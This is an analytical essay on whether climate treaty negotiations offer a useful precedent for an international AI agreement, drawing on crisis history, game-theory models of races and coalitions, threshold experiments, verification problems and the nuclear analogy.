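| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Binding conventions on nuclear safety | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
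| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III rules on bank capital | Central banks, the G20 and a weaker forum that the board replaced |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Little between states, though Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, and UN norms from 2015 |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | A pandemic agreement with non-binding or missing terms on vaccines and money | A weakened World Health Organization |

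Chernobyl is the clearest example of a disaster leading to international agreement. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted conventions on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and on helping after one, which Cold War tensions had previously blocked. WannaCry fits the argument less well. The software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide, but Wilkinson and colleagues concede that it led to minimal international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led to little more international governance than WannaCry did.

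Wilkinson and colleagues think crises lead to lasting rules when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, people respect the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to carry out decisions. The financial crisis met all these conditions, but during the pandemic governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. An AI disaster could easily resemble the pandemic, particularly if one great power suspected another of causing it.

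Two of the four conditions depend on work done before the crisis, so this evidence is more useful to supporters of early bargaining than it first appears. The same is true of the paper's best example of a proposal prepared in advance. American officials had fully drafted an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of potent greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. But they had drafted it as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on the ozone layer with its own meetings, funding and habits of compliance, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

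Chesterman also believes that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, though he acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol came quickly. He traces the UN to the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The agency opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombings, when three countries already had nuclear weapons.

Negotiators who wait until governments care about AI need not also wait for voters to care. Leicht (2026), in *Seductive Salience*, warns that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning on, and the policy then depends more on the state of the economy than on its merits. He thinks prominence is good for blocking policies. In the United States, a loose coalition defeated attempts to impose a moratorium on AI regulation, then found that its members agreed on little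 else. Treaties need precision, so he advises having experts and officials prepare them out of public view for as long as possible, and expecting signatures only when leaders have a pressing reason to sign.

### The list that climate negotiators fixed in 1992

The best climate evidence for this view is Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised countries. Negotiators wrote it while climate was a minor issue for most governments, and they based it largely on which countries were rich or had belonged to the Soviet bloc. The convention called for one review of the list by the end of 1998. The parties added a few European states, most of them formed by the break-up of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998) recorded that no other country had asked to join. Since then only Malta and Cyprus have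 joined, both as members of the European Union.

The world economy changed much faster than the list. The figures below are approximate. Incomes are in dollars not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of every rise. Emissions include only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

| Country | In Annex I? | Income per person, 1992 | Income per person, 2024 | Emissions, 1992 (billion tonnes) | Emissions, 2024 (billion tonnes) |
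| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | $25,000 | $86,000 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| South Korea | No | $8,000 | $36,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| China | No | under $400 | $13,000 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| India | No | just over $300 | $2,700 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006 and now emits more carbon dioxide per person than the European Union. India's income has grown too, but it is still a poor country with low emissions per person, and the Annex I list treats it the same as South Korea. Some placements were odd from the start. In 1992, Singapore was left out of Annex I although it was already richer per person than Greece or Portugal, which were both included.

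The division gave American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol their best argument. The Senate had objected in 1997 to a treaty without commitments from developing countries. Four years later Bush (2001), in *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, rejected Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the American economy. The 80 per cent figure makes sense as a share of population, but the industrialised countries on the list still produced more than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In a speech a few months later, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Bush (2001) pointed out that China, the second-largest emitter, had no obligations under Kyoto, though he acknowledged that the United States was the largest. *George Bush*, by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian environmental group,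 called his accusation against India false.

As with the Senate, it is hard to tell how much of this was a reason and how much an excuse. The division also shaped the talks themselves, and the evidence for this is better. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, used the daily summaries in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin to collect 62,097 occasions between 1995 and 2013 when one country or coalition supported or opposed another in the climate talks. For instance, when the EU suggested in 1999 that more countries should eventually limit their emissions, China and India answered that the main responsibility lay with Annex I countries. The researchers coded this as conflict with the EU and cooperation between China and India.

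They then estimated how likely an exchange was to be cooperative, allowing for differences in income, emissions, region, trade, aid and past behaviour. Two countries on the same side of the division were 7 to 27 per cent more likely to cooperate than two on opposite sides. The effect did not strengthen over the years, as it should have if a growing sense of shared identity had been the cause. It was strongest among countries outside Annex I when the subject was cutting emissions, which suggests that these countries were protecting their exemption. The summaries leave out who said what in closed meetings, where much of the bargaining happens, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

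Argentina's experience in 1998 shows how strong this incentive was. It wanted to adopt a voluntary emissions target, but the treaties offered no way to do so outside Annex I, and it might have lost aid by joining. Other developing countries had reason to object, because one volunteer would put pressure on the rest. *The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) examined attempts by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Turkey to change their position and found that onerous procedures and contentious politics hindered them.

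The Paris Agreement removed the division between developed and developing countries over emissions cuts but left much of the division over money. A second list from 1992, Annex II, names the countries that must pay, and it includes Greece and Portugal but not South Korea, Singapore or Qatar. At the Baku conference in 2024, rich countries wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute. The parties set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead, and only encouraged developing countries to contribute.

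This record is a reason for caution about early agreements, but not quite a reason to wait. In 1992 it was reasonable to exempt a country with an income under $400 a person. The mistake was to name countries instead of setting a level of income or emissions at which duties would begin. The Montreal Protocol, as Castro and Kammerer note, gave developing countries more time and technical help but did not exempt them altogether. Waiting might not have produced a better list. Climate was far more prominent by Copenhagen, and China still refused a binding target, although by then it had an exemption to defend. An AI treaty that named the United States and China as the only states with duties would give every other country the same reason to protect its exemption, including any that later developed advanced models.

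### Why disasters were not enough

People who have spent years waiting for a climate disaster to change politics tend to be sceptical of Leicht's view. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a veteran climate campaigner, lists overestimating what a crisis can do among the movement's mistakes. The changes that followed Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Pakistan floods of 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 were nowhere near the scale of the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues also count climate as a failure, and blame disputes over responsibility and governments' inability to win support for expensive measures.

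The campaigner borrows the philosopher Roman Krznaric's view that rapid, transformative change needs three things at once: a crisis that destabilises the existing system, a disruptive movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace what is failing. Climate had plenty of disasters and ideas, but for a long time it lacked a powerful movement. Things began to shift somewhat when school strikers, divestment campaigners and a group of elderly Swiss women who went to court took up the cause.

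By this account, AI has policy proposals but no broad movement. Many people read the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a warning about autonomous AI. The campaigner thinks the lack of a broad movement is why the incident seemed to be following the usual course of shock, then reassurance, then other news.

Krznaric's conditions do not fit every case. Regulators agreed on Basel III in 2010, a year before the Occupy movement began, and no mass movement brought about the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl. In both cases governments wanted to prevent a repetition, and the remedy did not require giving up banking or nuclear power. A movement probably matters more when the remedy threatens a large industry, as phasing out fossil fuels does and limiting AI development would. Climate disasters tend to strike one region at a time, so they rarely meet the condition of equal harm to all the major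 powers.

Leicht thinks a popular movement to pause AI would fail and make compromise harder, while the campaigner thinks such a movement is what's missing. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* offers some evidence that one would be difficult to build. It tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries, and found that they changed people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action. Still, the climate record only partly supports Leicht's quiet diplomacy. Experts and officials did most of the work on the 1992 convention, with little public pressure over its details, but the terms they reached required very little of governments.

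### A crisis that comes too late

Leicht admits that waiting until every government sees AI clearly may mean starting far too late. The damage from waiting on climate builds up over decades, and governments can still limit future harm. With AI, the first event serious enough to change their minds might be the catastrophe a treaty was meant to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful system. A smaller disaster might come first, but nobody can count on that.

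Even a survivable crisis might leave only days to negotiate. Leicht's own cautionary example is the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined expert advice because the public wanted Germany punished. Chesterman, drawing on the technology scholar David Collingridge, describes a general dilemma in which early rules may target the wrong thing, but waiting to target them better makes them harder to impose. An agreement drafted in advance helps with the wording, but leaders cannot train inspectors during an emergency summit.

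The two largest powers have reached one small agreement on AI without a disaster to prompt it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that more such rules are possible while there are only about two dozen leading developers, and that commercial ties will make agreement harder later. But neither leader was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Leicht's argument is about promises that would require them to give something up, and there is not yet a counterexample to it from AI.

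## The case that climate is the wrong precedent

Supporters of early bargaining and supporters of waiting both use the climate talks as evidence, so both assume that the two problems work in similar ways. Some critics doubt this because AI is developing faster than the climate is changing and may reward whoever develops it first. Others think the comparison makes agreement on AI look too difficult, because far fewer actors would have to agree.

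### Twenty-seven years, or three

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and adopted the Paris Agreement 27 years later, in 2015. The UN appointed its AI panel in February 2026. At the same pace, an AI equivalent of the Paris Agreement would arrive in 2053.

Several people who build AI expect it to match human abilities long before then. In October 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon'*). His co-founder Shane Legg has given "minimal AGI" a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). Minimal AGI would be able to do the mental tasks that most people can, and Legg expected full AGI three to six years later.

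The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, expects even faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

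Wider panels expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a strict definition of AGI, under which an affordable commercial system must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have good records at predicting world events, said 2047.

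The recent record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's forecast would put AGI between 2028 and 2035, though a correction for short forecasts may not suit longer ones.

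These dates refer to different things, but even the experts' 2050 comes before 2053. Speed is therefore a reason not to copy the climate process, and it weakens the case for waiting more than it weakens the case for starting early. It could also make agreement easier in one respect, because leaders who cut emissions accept the burden now for benefits that mostly arrive after they have left office, whereas a president who believed Hassabis would expect to be in office, or only recently out of it, when the consequences of AI arrived.

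### Few builders, large benefits

Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has only a handful of leading labs and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, suggests that this might make AI the more tractable problem, at least for now. A country with one per cent of emissions can do almost nothing about warming by itself, but the United States or China could remove much of the danger from AI by restraining its own developers, provided the other did not catch up. In economic models of treaties, small groups also tend to hold together more easily than large ones.

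But the contrast is smaller if one counts governments instead of emitters. China, the United States and India produce about half of the world's carbon dioxide, yet the climate talks were still difficult. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) even describes AI as having more diverse actors than climate, as well as faster development and more immediate competition. Whether AI involves fewer actors seems to depend on the activity. Few organisations can train the most capable models, but many can use them, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. A treaty about training could have few members for now, which is another reason to start early.

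A small number of rivals may also compete harder. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of arms races and patent races. In this model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging them to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Countries would also give up more by limiting AI than by limiting fossil fuels. The campaigner says nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels did power two centuries of economic growth, but a country can replace much of its coal with solar panels and still have electricity. Grey and Segerie list alternative technologies among the reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded. With AI, however, the knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine may also help it design a pathogen. Narrower systems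 could supply some of the benefits, but a government that limited the most capable models would probably give up others.

On the other hand, AI's large benefits give negotiators something to offer, whereas climate negotiators mostly had costs to divide. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

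### Why an AI race may not get easier

A more fundamental objection is that climate cooperation should become more attractive as damage mounts, while cooperation on AI might not. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) explains this using two standard games.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In a stag hunt, each player does best when both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst outcome. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if confident enough that the other will.

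The table shows how the blogger ranks the outcomes for two countries, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each pair is for country A.

| What the countries do | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AI race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only A holds back | 1, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Only B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Neither holds back | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

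In the short term, climate is a prisoner's dilemma. If country B cuts its emissions, country A gets a payoff of 4 by polluting and 3 by cutting. If B pollutes, A gets 2 by polluting and 1 by cutting. A does better by polluting in both cases, and the same is true for B. In the long term, a stable climate is worth more than anything a country could gain by polluting, so A prefers to cut if B does. A still does better by polluting if B pollutes, but both will cut if each trusts the other to do so.

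The blogger thinks this change happens because the damage is visible, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish defectors, and they gain less from defecting as the damage grows. Fishing works the same way, because boats that overfish eventually have nothing left to catch.

An AI race may lack all three. A lead in AI does not run out with use and may grow. If the winner can lock in its advantage, there is no later round in which to punish it. Rivals also cannot easily see how large the lead is or whether the leader has cut corners on safety. The payoff from racing alone therefore stays at 4. Whether AI would bring permanent dominance matters little, as long as decision-makers believe it would.

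The climate half of this argument is too optimistic. The table has only two countries, so each one's cuts make a large difference to both. But a small country's cuts barely affect the warming it suffers, however bad that warming is, so mounting damage does not by itself give it a reason to cut. Where countries' incentives have improved, cheap clean energy is a large part of the reason. The climate campaigner points out that China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. If climate is any guide, better and cheaper ways of building AI safely could change countries' incentives more than mounting damage would.

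### If the racer might lose control

The blogger gives the best counterargument to the AI column. The 4 for racing alone assumes that the racer can control what it builds. Suppose instead that a lone racer loses control with probability *p*, and that losing control is as bad for it as being left behind, which ranks as 1. If one treats the rankings as amounts, racing against a country that holds back is worth

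4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

Holding back is worth 3, so it is the better reply once *p* exceeds 1/3. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, because a country that holds back while the other races gets 1 instead of 2. So the danger of losing control turns the race into a stag hunt, and each side still has to believe that the other will stop. If *q* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worthwhile only when

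*p* × *q* > 1/3

If the chance of losing control is one half, for example, a government needs to be more than two-thirds sure of its rival.

These figures are only illustrative, because the original numbers rank the outcomes but don't measure how much better one is than another. If winning were worth 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 7/9 before holding back was the better response to a cooperator. If losing control were worth −10 instead of 1, a *p* of just over 7 per cent would be enough. Much of the disagreement about an AI treaty is about these two values, so governments could agree on the probability of losing control and still disagree about whether to race.

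Evidence could still move them. The blogger suggests demonstrating that powerful models fail in ways their makers did not intend, which would raise *p*, and monitoring computation, which would raise *q*. Public disasters might help too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. But if criminals misused a model to attack a power grid, governments would learn little about whether a careful developer could control a much more capable one.

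Theft would also make winning the race less valuable. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon built a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. This is one reason they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The risk of theft should make the leader less eager to race, though it also gives the follower a reason to let the leader pay for the research.

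### Checking, reversing and measuring

Emissions are relatively easy to check. A tonne of a given fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a statistician can estimate a country's fossil emissions from the fuel it burns. AI training is harder to check because it happens inside data centres that may also do ordinary work, and its product is a file. The chips are physical, but they are also hard to track. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that advanced Nvidia chips that the United States had not approved for export to China were running in at least two data centres linked to a blacklisted company, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

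An AI treaty would also need stricter checks than a climate treaty. If a country secretly exceeded its emissions limit by a little, it would add slightly to warming and others could respond the following year, whereas secretly training one very capable model might give it a lead that others could not reverse. The difficulty of verification therefore counts strongly against an AI treaty. Still, governments could check one another's emissions fairly well for most of the past thirty years, and being able to do so did not lead them to accept large cuts.

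Some climate damage, such as the extinction of species, is permanent, but each year's emissions do only part of the harm, so governments get many chances to correct a mistake. Grey and Segerie point out that after an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover, nobody could learn from the failure. But restraint is easier to reverse with AI than with climate. A company can stop a training run in a day and restart it later, while replacing a country's power stations takes decades. An unnecessary pause would delay useful discoveries, and a country that paused alone might lose its lead, but if both sides paused together, they would lose mainly time. These differences support acting on less evidence than governments demanded for climate.

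Climate negotiators also had a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so they could set a total, divide it and compare offers. AI has no unit as good, because the capabilities that a given amount of training computation can produce keep changing. Without an agreed unit, it is hard to judge whether a country that opens its laboratories to inspectors has conceded as much as one that closes a data centre.

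But a number can also mislead people. The campaigner says that many came to treat 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds, some with effects that unfold over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The numbers still focused attention and gave campaigners something to hold governments to, which raises the question of whether countries would cooperate if there were a real cliff edge.

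### An experiment with a hidden threshold

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this question in a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. They divided the students into 40 groups of ten and did not mention climate. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost money from a separate €20 that the experimenters had given everyone.

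The students first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then chose once how much to contribute. In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. A spinning wheel settled the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

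| Threshold | Loss | Average target proposed | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Known | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Known | Uncertain | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Known | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold proposed more than those who did, but contributed about half as much. They pledged an average of nearly 16 chips each, slightly more than the other groups, but most of them broke their pledges. Of the students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged.

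The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150, ten players who buy 15 chips each spend €6 apiece and avoid losing €15. A player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 but causes everyone, including that player, to lose €15. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, which sets out the theory, describes this as a case where "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a missing chip in that range raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs each player about 15 cents, plus the 5 cents each loses for any missing chip. The player who didn't buy it saves €1 while the group loses €2, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

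Better science helps cooperation only if it locates the tipping point very precisely. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation changed sharply when uncertainty about the threshold crossed a certain level. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no group in that experiment succeeded when the threshold was known only to lie between 140 and 160, while four in ten did when the range was 145 to 155.

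Hurlstone and colleagues then tested warnings that arrive partway through the game. In their experiment, 240 people at an Australian university played ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups had a known threshold of $120, and others had an uncertain one that could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some of the groups with an uncertain threshold unexpectedly learned that it lay within a narrower range.

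| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | 70% |

The most precise warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds, though with ten groups of each kind the improvement from 30 to 70 per cent could be chance. Only two of the ten groups given that warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this required just $2 more from each player than a fair share of $120. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so warning governments about dangerous climate change probably did some good.

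The players were students playing for small sums, and unlike governments, they all had equal resources and equal amounts to lose. But their behavior resembles that of the leaders at Copenhagen, who agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged much smaller emissions cuts than that limit required.

### What this implies for AI

AI's danger point is even less well known than climate's. The students knew that a threshold existed, what counted towards it and how likely each possible value was. In a related experiment, cooperation was particularly poor when players did not know these probabilities. Governments discussing AI do not agree on whether a threshold exists, or on whether it would depend on computation, on particular abilities or on how many people had access to a model.

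The students cooperated well when only the size of the loss was uncertain. Even the smallest possible loss in the experiment was €10, more than the €6 it cost to avoid it. Experts also disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but a government that thinks the loss might be zero has much less reason to cooperate than the students did.

An AI developer might also cross the danger threshold alone. In both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold and the loss, one player had contributed far less than promised. Each developer would have a strong selfish reason to stop before AI became dangerous if everyone knew where that point was, but without that knowledge, each can reasonably think that the next model will probably be safe.

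Governments could choose a line themselves, such as a failed safety test, as in the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. Everyone would know where the line was, but also that going slightly past it might do no harm, so fear of disaster would not deter governments from crossing it. A test could instead serve as an early warning, but the experiments suggest that it would have to locate the danger to within about 10 per cent, and current tests are far less precise.

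Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using trade to enforce agreements when natural consequences are not enough to enforce them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, so that they lost more by staying out than they gained by free-riding. They also recommend technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, like those that cut oil pollution from tankers. Advanced chips might suit a trade penalty because so few companies make them. In November 2026, according to the AI Forecast Ledger, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules. But those rules were meant to keep computing power from China, and an AI treaty would need China as a member. Access to chips can reward joining only if the United States is willing to sell them to a rival that joins.

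### Nuclear weapons as the other precedent

Researchers who want a closer match than climate often choose nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, and both could give one great power an advantage over another. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from private companies, and poses risks that experts still dispute.

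The blogger adds that AI rivalry lacks the conditions that kept nuclear rivalry fairly stable. A country that suffered a nuclear attack could still retaliate, but a country that lost the race to superintelligence might be unable to. Inspectors can detect nuclear tests from a distance, and governments had decades to build treaties and habits around the weapons. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, propose a substitute for retaliation in which states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to disable the data centres involved. A state would have to notice a rival's project in time, and an attack could start a war.

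Early efforts to control nuclear technology also failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. That treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, so the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect agreement much sooner than the climate precedent does.

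Hatz argues that a precedent need not match closely to be useful, since it can show which policies would fail under different conditions. By that standard, climate negotiations are still a useful precedent for AI, particularly for how governments behave when each would rather others paid for prevention. Nuclear history is a better guide than climate to a race that one side thinks it can win.

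## Free-riding and domestic conflict as causes of weak commitments

Economists usually blame the weakness of climate treaties on free-riding, in which countries benefit from others' efforts without making any of their own. Some political scientists disagree. They think governments held back because coal companies, steelmakers and motorists, who stood to lose from climate policy, had more influence at home than the people who stood to gain. The disagreement matters for AI because negotiators can counter free-riding with a treaty that rewards members or penalises outsiders, but treaty design can do much less about a powerful domestic industry.

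### What a selfish country does

A country that cares only about itself still has some reason to cut emissions, because it suffers part of the damage. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), such a country charges its polluters only for the damage that falls on the country itself. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and the country makes up a tenth of the world economy, it sets a carbon price of $2.50. Given the actual sizes of countries, the global average price is about 12 per cent of the price that would be best for the world as a whole.

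A treaty should close that gap, but no outside authority can force a state to sign one or keep its word. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to join and comply. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined such treaties with two models. In one, countries decide once whether to join. In the other, they deal with each other indefinitely and can punish cheats, but only in ways they would still want to carry out when the time came. In both models, a treaty on a problem that many countries share can attract many members if full cooperation would gain them little, but only a few will stay in if the gains are large.

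### Why the fourth member leaves

The Stanford economist Bård Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a version of this result that a reader can check by hand. Suppose *m* identical countries have signed a treaty, and each cuts its emissions by an amount *x* beyond what it would have done alone. Every unit cut is worth *c* to each of the other countries. The cost to the country making the cut rises with the square of its size, and *b* sets how steeply. A member's payoff is

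*c*(*m* − 1)*x* − *bx*²/2

If the members choose the cut that is best for them as a group, each cuts (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*. A country that leaves makes no extra cut, and the remaining members each cut somewhat less because the group is smaller. The table sets *b* and *c* to 1.

| Members | Each member's cut | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
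| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

With two members, each knows that the other will stop cutting if it leaves, so both stay. With four, a country that leaves avoids the cost of its own cut of 3, while the other three each cut 2 instead of 3, so its net benefit is 6 instead of 4.5. With three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, so the largest stable group has three countries.

The limit of three does not depend on *b* or *c*, because a change in either one scales both payoffs by the same proportion. Cheaper solar panels would lower *b* and lead the three members to cut emissions more, but would not bring in a fourth member. News that the damage was worse than expected would not bring in a fourth either.

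Real treaties are often much larger than the simple model's three countries. Thirty-seven countries took on binding limits under Kyoto, and economists call this mismatch the "paradox of international agreements". The number three comes partly from the shape the model assumes for costs and benefits. Harstad also shows that larger groups can hold together if countries invest in clean technology and can choose how long their agreement lasts. When one country leaves, the others may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest little under a short agreement, because a country that has already built its wind farms can expect a tighter limit in the next round. Leaving therefore hurts a country more than the simple model suggests.

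### Modest promises, more members

Under Kyoto, governments bargained over one another's targets. Under Paris, each government writes its own, and one might expect it to offer only what it was going to do anyway. Harstad thinks it will offer slightly more, because it cannot be sure that the others will accept or ratify the deal and a better offer reduces the risk. Each country then acts as if it gave the other members' welfare a weight *w*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The weight comes from the bargaining procedure and has nothing to do with generosity. Each member now cuts

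*x* = *w*(*m* − 1)*c*/*b*

Putting this into the payoff formula, staying is worth *w*(1 − *w*/2)(*m* − 1)²*c*²/*b*. A country that leaves pays nothing and benefits from *m* − 1 others, each cutting *w*(*m* − 2)*c*/*b*, so leaving is worth *w*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)*c*²/*b*. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

*m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*

A weight of 1 gives the three members of the previous example, and a weight of 0.1 gives 21.

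| | 3 members, *w* = 1 | 21 members, *w* = 0.1 | 21 members cooperating fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each member's cut | 2*c*/*b* | 2*c*/*b* | 20*c*/*b* |
| Total cut | 6*c*/*b* | 42*c*/*b* | 420*c*/*b* |
| Each member's payoff | 2*c*²/*b* | 38*c*²/*b* | 200*c*²/*b* |

Each country in the large group cuts exactly as much as each country in the small one. The total is seven times larger only because seven times as many countries take part, and it is still a tenth of what the 21 could achieve together. The outcome in the third column is unattainable because any one of the 21 would do better by leaving.

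Countries also find modest promises easier to keep. Harstad shows that if all members respond to any cheating by going back to doing nothing extra, they will keep their promises when *w* ≤ 2*δ*, where *δ* is how much a government values the next period compared with this one. Governments must therefore value the next period at least half as much as the present when *w* is 1, but only a twentieth as much when *w* is 0.1. This may be why the Paris targets did not need to be legally binding.

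Harstad argues that governments tried the Kyoto method first because some countries will take part on almost any terms, and this demanding method works better when there are enough of them. In the example above, seven countries that never left and cooperated fully would cut 42*c*/*b*, as much as the 21 with modest pledges. Ten such countries would be slightly better off than under the broad agreement, even though they would bear the cost of cuts that benefit everyone. In the 1990s the rich countries looked like such a group, and most developing countries still emitted little. By the 2010s the emerging economies emitted too much to leave out. The committed group was also shrinking, since Canada had withdrawn from Kyoto in 2011 and Japan and Russia had declined new targets.

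This fits the history well, but there are only two treaties to compare it with, and Harstad knew how both had turned out. Nobody has measured *w*. The need to avoid a vote in the US Senate also explains much of the change without game theory.

### Making outsiders pay

Harstad thinks access to markets may be one of the few inducements strong enough to make an agreement both broad and deep. Nordhaus proposed using it in a "climate club". Members would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could reach by a tax or by selling permits, and would charge a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon had gone into a product, because it is meant to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries but expect them to take on the duties once they reached middle income, a kind of rule the 1992 convention lacked.

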